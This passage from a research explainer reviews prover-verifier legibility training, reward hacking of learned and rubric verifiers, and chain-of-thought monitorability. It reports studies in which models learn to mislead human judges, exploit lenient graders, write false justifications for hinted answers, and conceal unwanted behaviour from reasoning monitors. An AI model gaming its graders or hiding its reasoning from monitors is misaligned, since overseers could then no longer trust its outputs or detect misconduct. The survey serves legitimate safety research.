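Kim and Lee ran a similar game with much smaller models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the base for the verifier. The prover solved 9.6% of 1,024 school-maths problems before training, 57.0% after correctness-only training, and only 22.3% after checkability training. Checkability training therefore produced about a quarter of the improvement that correctness-only training did, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment.

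This result shows that developers can't rely on the gap always being 20 points, but I would not read it as evidence that small models always lose more accuracy. Kim and Lee ran the game as a baseline for their own method. Their verifier was about a fifth of the prover's size, closer in size than in OpenAI's main experiment, and they suspect that the prover did worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

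Kim and Lee also object to Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness because it requires the prover always to be correct. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. By this definition, a prover that gets 22% of problems right can still be perfectly checkable, and the tax is a side effect of a particular training method that isn't necessary for checkability.

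Whether training for checkability is worth the loss in accuracy depends partly on how well a filter would work without it. Suppose the checkable prover is right 60% of the time and a prover without that training is right 80% of the time. If the verifier accepts 90% of the checkable prover's correct solutions, 54 of every 100 samples are both correct and accepted. The more accurate prover matches that if the verifier accepts just 67.5% of its correct solutions. If the verifier accepts more than 75% of them, the checkable prover can't match it even if the verifier accepts all its correct solutions. In that case, the argument for training has to rest on fewer accepted mistakes, or on outputs that nobody filters.

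### Did clear writing become a habit?

That last argument assumes that training gives the prover a lasting tendency to write clearly. The experiments support this assumption. The contractors judged the prover's unfiltered solutions to test problems it had not trained on, so the clear style carries over to new school-maths problems when no verifier is present.

The training also works for readers who had no influence on the reward. Solutions that were easier for the small verifier model to judge were also easier for people to judge, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. The prover could have learned to write in a way that suited only that model, so this result is the best evidence that training rewarded something more general than one verifier's preferences.

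It is less clear how much of its style the prover learned from the game and how much it already had. The starting model had been trained on human-written maths, and the final prover was about as legible as the starting model. OpenAI's examples suggest the writing did change. The starting model's solution to Shawna's problem goes straight to her age, while the solution from round 5 starts with Aliya's age and shows where in the question each number comes from. But this is one problem, and OpenAI chose the examples. Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training from a model without the extra maths training and found similar training dynamics, though they don't report whether people found the resulting solutions legible.

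The largest gap is that the study covers only one dataset of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on more diverse tasks could also make solutions legible in areas without known answers, but they didn't test this. A prover that explains problems about ages and paint costs step by step might still write unreadable code. They also report no test of whether the model keeps its legible style after further training for another purpose, which matters because developers often train a model in several stages.

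A fairly direct test would be to give questions from another field, such as programming or science, to a prover trained on school maths. Researchers would measure how often the intended verifier accepts its correct and its incorrect answers, and compare the results with those for the starting model and for a prover trained only for correctness. Repeating the measurements after a further stage of ordinary training would show how long the habit lasts.

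Even if the prover kept writing clearly after training, that would not make it honest, since the same prover writes clear but deceptive solutions in its sneaky role.

### Later work with formal checks

Researchers have also trained models with feedback from proof checkers, which are much harder to fool than learned verifiers. Several earlier systems of this kind prove formal theorems. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof checker to train models on logic problems written in English. The model receives a set of facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It also receives a translation of the problem into the formal language of the proof system Lean.

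The model writes three separate lines of reasoning. In one, it argues that the statement is true and includes a formal proof. In another, it argues that the statement is false and includes a proof of its negation. In the third, it considers whether the facts are insufficient to decide. Lean checks the proofs, and the model then gives its final answer.

The reward has two parts. The first applies to the whole response and depends on the final answer and the layout. The second applies only to the text of one line of reasoning and depends on whether its verdict is right, whether Lean accepts its proof, and whether the verdict agrees with the proof and the final answer. If the model rightly concludes that a statement is true but its proof fails, it gets credit for the verdict but not for the proof. A reward based only on the final answer would give this response the same score as one with a valid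 proof.

When the system is in use, the model can also repair a rejected proof up to three times with the help of Lean's error messages. With training and repair together, accuracy averaged 96.5% for Qwen3-8B on six sets of logic problems, 1.8 percentage points above the best competing method. The advantage was 6.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues also measured the parts separately:

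| Set-up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| English problems only, no training | 80.7% |
| With the Lean translation, no training | 90.0% |
| Translation and training on random rewards | 91.9% |
| Translation and training on final answers | 92.7% |
| Translation and training on checked reasoning | 93.7% |
| Translation and repair, no training | 92.6% |
| Translation, training on checked reasoning, and repair | 96.5% |

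Most of the improvement came from the translation, before any training. Checking the reasoning during training improved results by only about one percentage point over training on final answers. That is 16 or 17 problems out of 1,700, and part of the difference could be due to chance. Training with random rewards produced more than two thirds of the gain from training on final answers, which suggests that much of that gain had little to do with what the reward measured.

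Two tests by Chen and colleagues give stronger evidence that the model learns from feedback on individual lines of reasoning. When they swapped the feedback for the "true" and "false" arguments, accuracy fell to 72.8%. When they applied each piece of feedback to the whole response, accuracy was 90.8%, lower than with training on final answers alone.

*VeriLogic* shows no sign of a legibility tax, since accuracy didn't fall when the reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. This may be because Lean accepts any valid proof, however hard it is for a person to follow, whereas a weak verifier penalizes correct work it can't verify. Lean also doesn't need a sneaky prover to make it robust. But it can't check whether the formal version matches the English, and it doesn't check the informal reasoning around the proof.

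The study provides limited evidence for a habit. When the model had to answer without writing any reasoning, its advantage over the best competing method shrank to between 0.3 and 0.8 points, which suggests that the method helps mainly through the reasoning the model writes down. However, Chen and colleagues drew the training and test problems from the same six datasets, so they did not test transfer to a new kind of task. They also kept only problems whose translation passed Lean's checks, and they kept true and false statements only if they had an accepted proof. This filtering excludes the cases where formal checking would fail. They did not measure whether people or weaker models found the reasoning easier to judge.

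Writing usable proofs remained difficult. In the repair test, the share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% at first to 76.4% by the last repair, while the share of formal translations it accepted rose from 58.0% to 99.6%.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports a related improvement with SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. A model with access to a solver can still write formulas that misrepresent the question or prove something trivial. After training that included imitating worked examples, the models wrote formulas that matched the question more closely, were less often trivial, and were more consistent across attempts. This consistency suggests that the models had learned a habit, though specifically one of writing for a solver.

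Models have received less of this kind of training for ordinary reasoning in words. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) describes a system that extracts mathematical identities from a model's reasoning as the model writes, and checks them with a program that uses little compute. The system requires no training, but it can check only what the model happens to state. The paper proposes training models to state such intermediate claims even when they don't need them to reach the answer, but leaves this to future work.

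## How training can teach the prover to satisfy the verifier instead of being correct

A formal proof checker leaves the prover little to exploit, but most questions need a learned verifier, which will make mistakes. If the prover never changes, a developer can measure those mistakes and allow for them. But training the prover with the verifier's score as its reward can make the same mistakes far more common.

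### From a rare mistake to the usual answer

In the earlier invented example, the prover is right 60% of the time and the verifier badly overrates one output in a thousand. Suppose correct solutions score 2, ordinary mistakes 0 and the overrated mistakes 3, and the verifier accepts anything above 1. It then accepts one in every 400 wrong solutions, which would look excellent in any calibration test.

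If the prover is then trained on the verifier's score alone, it will come across the verifier's weakness by chance. A batch of a thousand solutions has a 63% chance of including at least one incorrect solution that the verifier overrates. That solution receives the highest reward in the batch, so the update makes it slightly more probable. Later batches contain more solutions like it, which also receive the top reward.

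A simple model of this process multiplies the probability of each kind of solution by $e^{s \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here $s$ is the amount of training pressure so far. (The same formula gives the best trade-off between the average score and a KL penalty of weight $1/s$, so a weaker penalty permits more pressure.)

| Pressure (s) | Average score | Accuracy | Overrated mistakes | Share of wrong solutions accepted |
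|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 60.0% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 1.84 | 91.4% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.99 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 4 | 2.08 | 91.6% | 8.3% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 2.40 | 59.8% | 40.2% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 2.83 | 16.8% | 83.2% | Almost 100% |

At first, training replaces ordinary mistakes with correct solutions, and accuracy climbs to almost 98%. But the verifier's false-positive rate rises from 0.25% to 50%, even though the verifier hasn't changed, because most of the mistakes it could catch have disappeared while those it can't catch have become more common. With more optimization pressure, the score keeps rising while accuracy collapses. Filtering the prover's outputs with the same verifier would then achieve almost nothing, since hardly any of the remaining mistakes score below the threshold.

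In real training, an update that makes one overrated mistake more likely can also make similar mistakes more likely on other problems, so the takeover could be faster than in the table. Training can also reinforce very rare mistakes, because a long run is likely to sample them. If a run has 8,000 steps with 500 solutions each, a mistake that the prover writes once in a million outputs has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once.

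### Rewarding the verifier's score and nothing else

Kirchner and colleagues ran much the same experiment with real models, called "iterative goodharting". The prover has no helpful or sneaky role, and its reward is the verifier's score minus the usual small KL penalty. Each round continues until the prover's accuracy on its training problems, averaged over the last 80 steps, falls below 20%. If the earlier estimate of about 40% accuracy for the starting model is right, the prover ends each round about half as accurate as it began.

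The researchers then collect solutions from every stage of the round, half correct and half incorrect, and add them to the verifier's training data for the next round. Known answers therefore still help train the verifier, but they don't directly affect the prover's reward.

Retraining the verifier generally delayed the collapse. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds of retraining to withstand the prover for 8,000 steps. Verifiers with between about a three-hundredth and a hundredth of the prover's compute improved the most. Smaller verifiers and one as large as the prover improved less, and one with a thousandth of the prover's compute got worse in some rounds. When the researchers attacked retrained verifiers of two sizes using the role-based rewards, robustness increased in some cases but not others.

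Contractors judged the prover's solutions from the end of three successive rounds, and their accuracy did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that the solutions became no easier to judge, because it comes from the flawed ten-person pilot, and such a small group could easily miss a modest gain. The solutions also came from provers that had presumably just collapsed, whereas the helpful solutions in the main study came from provers that were still working. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack evidence of an improvement in legibility.

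### What labels and sneaky examples add

Unlike iterative goodharting, role-based training (described in the previous section) includes the ground-truth label in the prover's reward and uses a separate role to produce wrong solutions on purpose.

The invented scores for Shawna's problem illustrate the effect of the label. If the score is the whole reward, the reward for the convincing mistake (75) is 0.5 above the batch average, so an update that favours above-average solutions makes the mistake more common. In the helpful role, the same mistake gets a reward of −0.5, below the average of −0.25, so the update makes it less common.

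Role-based training rewards the prover for convincing mistakes only under the sneaky prompt. The verifier can therefore learn from these mistakes without the prover first having to make them in its helpful role. In iterative goodharting, the verifier is trained on such mistakes only once the prover has started to make them, and the prover makes many of them while it is collapsing. Those mistakes may be poor practice for a verifier that will later face a competent prover, which would explain this verifier's uneven resistance to the role-based attacks.

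Kirchner and colleagues' comparison can't show how much the labels in the reward and the sneaky role each contribute, because both change at once. The human results are also hard to compare, since the helpful solutions went to 75 contractors in the larger study. Separating the two effects would require a third kind of training, with labels in the reward but no sneaky role, and one human study covering all three kinds.

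Labels have limits too. They usually cover only the final answer, and many tasks have no known answers at all.

### Fooling people

Mistakes that fool a small verifier may also fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that they can. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to score highly on a second model's predictions of human approval.

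The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, which imitated the few simple tests that people tended to write. The researchers measured actual correctness with the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

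Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers about stories, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often they were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong output. The second measure covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
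|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the readers' own tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

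But the experiment has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the story at all. So neither it nor the model being trained could reliably tell which answer was right, and a plausible argument was the main thing left to reward. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

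Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the general reward, but restored the missing text, switched to a newer model and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human study or retest the other two settings. Wen's team responded that they limited the information deliberately, and that this is realistic because people often can't read a whole source either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention this.

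When Chandna and colleagues put the truncation back but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and they still saw no reward hacking. But they define hacking as true accuracy falling while the reward rises. This excludes runs where approval rises and accuracy stays flat, which is roughly what Wen's team reported.

The original error rates are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence about the narrower case where the verifier can't see the information that determines whether an answer is right, and so can reward only plausibility. Many real verifiers are in a similar position, such as a person who has three minutes to check an answer against a long source.

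### Rubrics instead of answers

When there is no answer key, developers increasingly use rubrics, which list what a good response should contain. A verifier marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well this method holds up in training.

The main prover was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on medical and science questions. In each run, the reward came from a single verifier, either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with stronger models on 76% to 83% of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. Three frontier models from different companies graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect training.

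To separate learning from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which a response had newly earned credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three reference verifiers reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}.$$

With the weak verifier, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward rose sharply, but the reward according to the three reference verifiers soon levelled off. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Provers with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier on medical questions about as much as the 7-billion-parameter prover did.

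Part of this rise could be mechanical, because once a prover stops improving, few new credits are genuine and the verifier's random errors make up more of the total. But random errors alone wouldn't push up the training reward. The weakly supervised prover also declined on an outside medical benchmark, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strongly supervised prover was still improving at the end.

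The exploited errors fall into three groups of similar size. The verifier gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it only implied something it should have stated, or when it covered the right topic without making the required claim. For example, a criterion for Shawna's problem might be "works out Shawna's age as three times Aliya's". The solution that ends in 75 works out an age for Shawna, but it uses five times Aliya's age, and a lenient verifier might still give it credit. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both verifiers, though the weak one made about seven times as many such errors.

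A better verifier did not fully solve this problem. After the prover was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier, the three frontier models preferred it to the untrained prover on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained prover on 78% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by almost three.

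The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things a response should include and less than 9% to errors it should avoid or facts the verifier had to confirm. A prover can therefore raise its score by adding claims, including false ones. This explanation rests on correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once. Still, it suggests that a prover can satisfy even an accurate verifier without being correct if the rubric doesn't fully test for correctness.

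### When a reward on reasoning is safe

Strong training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can hide misconduct instead of removing it. In other experiments, the reasoning stayed readable under similar training. *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to predict which will happen.

They divide the reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the text of the reasoning. The first affects what the model has to work out, and the second affects the words it writes while doing so. The two parts can stand in three relations:

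- They are in conflict if text that earns a high reward can't describe the work needed for a good output. An example is a model that gains by cheating on a test but loses reward if its reasoning mentions cheating.
- They are orthogonal if some text can earn a high reward and still describe the work accurately. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model can describe its cheating in capitals.
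- They are aligned if writing text that earns a high reward makes the model do work that improves the output, as when the reward favours sound steps in a derivation.

The framework assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and that the model does the important work in it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks. In one, models inserted hidden flaws into code while a monitor checked their reasoning for signs of this. In the other, models tracked a sequence of coin flips, and a length penalty forced them to use abbreviations that obscured what they were tracking.

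The researchers could classify each pair of rewards as aligned, orthogonal or conflicting before training, and these classifications correctly predicted the results. Monitors lost much of their ability to read the reasoning only when the rewards conflicted. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may be why some earlier experiments produced no hidden reasoning.

A reward for legibility can be aligned with the reward for correctness, orthogonal to it, or in conflict with it. On Shawna's problem, a solution that satisfies a verifier good at arithmetic has to state each age and show where it comes from. Writing those steps helps the prover reach 45, so the rewards are aligned. If the verifier only gives higher scores to solutions that open with "Let's see", the rewards are orthogonal. If a problem needs algebra that the verifier can't follow, the rewards are in conflict,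 because the prover must either give up the method, and perhaps the right answer, or use one method and write down another.

Training against the same verifier could therefore help the prover on easy problems and harm it on hard ones. To look for where this changes, a developer could sort problems by difficulty and check where the verifier starts to reject correct solutions. Applying the test results to verifiers in this way is an inference, because the tests measured whether a monitor could detect a hidden flaw or follow the coin flips, not whether a weak verifier could tell right answers from wrong ones.

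The prover can also give wrong answers when its rewards don't conflict. In iterative goodharting, the prover's accuracy collapsed even though there was no separate output reward that could conflict with the verifier's score.

### When the reward for the output is wrong

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect the reasoning either. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained models on rewards that depended only on the output but contradicted the task. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the models were rewarded for exceeding it. In another, the models compared two equally good responses and were rewarded for favoring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, a program earned the reward only if it passed some of its tests and failed others.

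Models trained on the faulty rewards showed the unwanted behaviour 87% of the time, compared with 5% for control models trained on the correct ones. A monitor that read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged 18% of the cases in which the model was pursuing some other goal. On the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

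A more capable monitor did only slightly better, because the reasoning often lacked the information it needed. This can happen even without an explicit contradiction. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the monitor still missed most of the overlong outputs.

"Degrades" in the title slightly overstates some of these results. Monitorability was low throughout training, so in most cases the reasoning failed to reflect a new behaviour rather than losing information it once contained. The collapsed coding traces are the clearest case of loss. The rewards are also more perverse than most real ones, since an ordinary incomplete test suite still rewards a program that passes every test.

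Yan and Hewitt also tried to make the reasoning more informative. They showed another model examples of outputs with high and low rewards and asked it to describe what earned high rewards. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's reward, then repeated the training with it in half the prompts, so that the model being trained learned to mention it in its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. The models still misbehaved 79% of the time, so the method mostly exposed the misbehaviour without preventing it. On one task, the monitor also wrongly flagged more of the properly trained models.

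### Warning signs

The training reward is a poor indicator that true quality is falling. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, even when true quality had been falling for some time. To detect such a decline, a developer needs at least one measurement that training doesn't optimize.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine for this. Every 20 steps, the training verifier and a stronger one from another model family both score the prover's responses to questions unlike those in training. The developer tracks four numbers:

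- the stronger verifier's score;
- the gap between the two verifiers' scores;
- the share of criteria that the training verifier marks as met and the stronger one rejects;
- the full reward on the training tasks.

If the reward and the gap both rise while the stronger verifier's score stays flat or falls, the prover is probably learning to satisfy its verifier instead of being correct. The stronger verifier's score also helps in testing a remedy, because the gap would shrink even if the remedy merely slowed training. The stronger verifier can also be wrong, and a later section covers how to choose one for auditing.

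On problems with known answers, the developer can re-estimate the false-positive rate at each checkpoint from the current prover's own mistakes, without a stronger verifier. In the invented example at the start of this section, that rate gives an earlier warning than accuracy. Out of 300 wrong solutions, the verifier accepts about one before training, 14 at a pressure of 1, and 151 at a pressure of 2, when accuracy is still close to its peak. But mistakes become scarce as the prover improves. At a pressure of 2, the developer would need to sample more than 12,000 solutions to find 300 wrong ones.

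Mahmoud and colleagues offer a measure that needs neither labels nor another verifier. They put the rubric $C$ in the prompt, let the prover write responses $o$ to a question $x$, and compare how probable the prover finds each response with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\ln \pi(o \mid x) - \ln \pi(o \mid x, C)\big].$$

A value near zero means that the prover already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. The value is normally negative and rises towards zero as the prover learns the rubric's criteria through training. With the weak verifier, it stopped rising midway through training. In every run, the value peaked within 100 steps of the reference verifiers' reward, and the two had a correlation of at least 0.91. But the value can't be used to detect a bad rubric, because a prover can learn to follow a bad rubric too.

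Some signs are easy to check. One is a sudden change in length, whether solutions grow to the maximum or reasoning shrinks to a phrase. Another is a lopsided set of answers. When Chandna and colleagues reran Wen's original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, which prompted the search through the code. A developer can also have a model describe the reward from high- and low-scoring outputs, as Yan and Hewitt did, and compare that description with what the reward is supposed to favour.

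Any such alarm needs testing before anyone relies on it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the verifier a known bias so that they can identify when the prover starts to exploit it, and explore whether an automated agent can find that moment in the training logs. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On misleading code that their own model had learned to write without anyone intending it, the detector did little better than guessing.

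## Keeping the solver separate: translated explanations and fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Many of these failures arise because one model has to be both right and convincing. A developer can instead train a solver only to give correct answers, and train a second model, the translator, to turn the solver's work into an explanation that the verifier can check. The verifier's score then never affects the solver's weights. Another compromise is to filter the prover's outputs and fine-tune the prover on the ones the verifier accepted, so that it writes more like them even without the filter.

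### A translator for the solver's work

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model to rewrite finished solutions, and Kim and Lee designed a game based on this idea. Their looser definition of completeness covers only correct solutions, so a system that is sometimes wrong can still be checkable as long as the verifier rejects its wrong answers.

The solver trains on final answers alone, and its weights then stay fixed. The translator reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even when the solver is wrong. One model plays two roles under different prompts:

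- The faithful translator writes a convincing explanation of the solver's answer.
- The sneaky translator writes a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. Its prompt includes the right answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

The verifier learns to classify the work of both. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the translator and verifier are complete and sound. The proof resembles the one for the original game but adds the case where the solver is wrong. Both roles then argue for a wrong answer, and the verifier has to reject both.

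In the experiment, the translator wrote four versions of each solution, and the researchers rescaled the verifier's four scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A version earned −2 if it changed the solver's answer or scored below average. Any other version earned its rescaled score if the solver was right and lost that amount if the solver was wrong.

The last rule is too weak to discourage persuasive explanations of wrong answers, though it seems meant to. Among four versions, no rescaled score can exceed about 1.7, so the loss is always smaller than the flat penalty of 2. Even when the solver is wrong, the translator gets a higher reward for being more convincing than average.

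### No loss of accuracy, almost by design

With the translator, accuracy on the test problems was 56.9%, one problem below the solver's own 57.0% and far above the 22.3% from Kim and Lee's ordinary prover-verifier game.

The translator therefore avoided the legibility tax, but its task was easy. Its prompt gave the solver's final answer and told it to end with that answer, which it did on 99.8% of the test problems. The gap to 22.3% may also overstate the benefit of separation. The ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason first, and it ended at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one, while the translator had eight rounds.

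None of these figures measures checkability. Kim and Lee ran no human study, and they don't report how often the verifier accepted correct and incorrect translations of the test problems. Their indirect evidence is that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in round 2 than in round 1, and that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. The models are the same two as in the ordinary game, and both are small and old by current standards. A preliminary run with a half-billion-parameter verifier produced little visible improvement in legibility.

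One of their sample problems gives a reason for caution. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The trained solver works out 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The faithful translation from round 8 states the 42, works out the 126 and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but answers 126.

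The two texts are nearly identical except for the final number, and the steps in the faithful one don't lead to its answer. A verifier that accepts 168 must have done the addition itself. In this one example, at least, the translation removed a step that the solver had written out.

### What a clear translation can hide

Even a complete translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. Suppose the solver writes the scrambled solution to Shawna's problem, and the translator turns it into 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, with a reason for each step. These steps are good grounds for the verifier to accept 45, whatever the solver did, because a valid proof supports its conclusion even if it was written afterwards.

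But suppose the solver had copied 45 from a leaked answer key. The translator could write the same explanation, and the verifier would be right to accept it. A user who took the explanation as evidence of the solver's ability would expect the solver to do equally well on problems outside the key. If the solver incorrectly answers 75, a faithful translator has to justify 75, because correcting the answer would be unfaithful.

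Kim and Lee prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but their reward compares only the final answers. A stricter test of faithfulness would be to change one step of the solver's work and check whether the translation changes too.

A model can also write a misleading account of its own answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time when it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them.

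Leaving out a hint is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than inventing a justification. As Exame reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

A plausible account can even make a verifier worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI published the result without giving the number of records or an explanation. In other tests, reasoning has helped monitors find problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. A developer should still test whether a translation reduces the verifier's errors rather than assume it does.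 The developer should also keep the solver's original work, since the translation can't replace it as evidence of what the solver did.

### Leaving the working reasoning unrewarded

The solver's original work is more useful as evidence if the solver hasn't been trained to make it look good. Separating the solver from the translator helps because the verifier's score rewards only the translation. Developers can do the same with a single reasoning model by rewarding only its final answer, not its working. This reduces the risk of teaching the model to hide its intent, which OpenAI had warned about in an earlier post.

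OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studies how much a monitor can learn from such working. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can see. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures it by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor flags by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest work scores 0.76, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score depends partly on the monitor, just as legibility depends partly on the reader.

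OpenAI built 13 evaluations of this kind. In some, the researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can detect how the change affected the answer. Others use maths problems that only a few known theorems can solve, and the monitor must identify which one the model used. Others use impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass the tests only by cheating.

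Monitors that read the working did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer working was generally easier to monitor. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and did not fall much afterwards. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI cautions that much larger runs could still reduce it.

The researchers also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred, and compared their monitorability at equal capability. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. But it takes more computing power to run, and OpenAI calls this extra computing power the monitorability tax. The tax also includes a small loss of capability, because the larger model would have gained more from the same extra computing power.

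A developer incurs the legibility tax by training a prover to write for a verifier. The monitorability tax can arise without any reward on the reasoning, because it comes from the choice of model and how long the model reasons. The evidence for this second tax is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, so one unusual run could distort the comparison, and measured capability only on maths, science and coding.

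In a further test, the researchers asked the models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint. Monitors got more information when they could read the working that the models wrote before replying than when they saw only the replies. A translation is closer to the reply than to the working because it is also written for a reader, which is another reason to keep the working.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

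A policy of not rewarding the working is easy to break by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had access to the working (the chain of thought, or CoT) during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI discovered the mistake with a new automated scan. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

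Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees, but it describes a possibility that the published evidence doesn't rule out. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of the graded attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, training could remove the mentions without removing the goal, and a general test of monitorability might show no change. The review estimates perhaps a 3% chance that training suppressed mentions of this kind. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic made the same mistake as OpenAI, exposing the working to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

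OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives early guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should require before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. One guideline is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover fine-tuning on a model's own outputs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

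Yan and Hewitt's results suggest, however, that hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, identifies two ways in which a reward on the output can still change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it, so if safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, the reward for the output reinforces both. The paper introduces a countermeasure for each effect and reports a better combination of monitorability and task performance than with ordinary training.

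Both effects occur only when the same model writes the reasoning and the rewarded output. Freezing the solver and training a separate translator therefore avoids them during the translator's training. It doesn't undo any changes the solver's own training made to its reasoning, and training on final answers alone can make that reasoning unreadable.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take the opposite approach and reward the reasoning directly. Their reward measures how much the reasoning reveals about the model's own output, so it needs no labels and no monitor for the model to fool. The quantity is mutual information:

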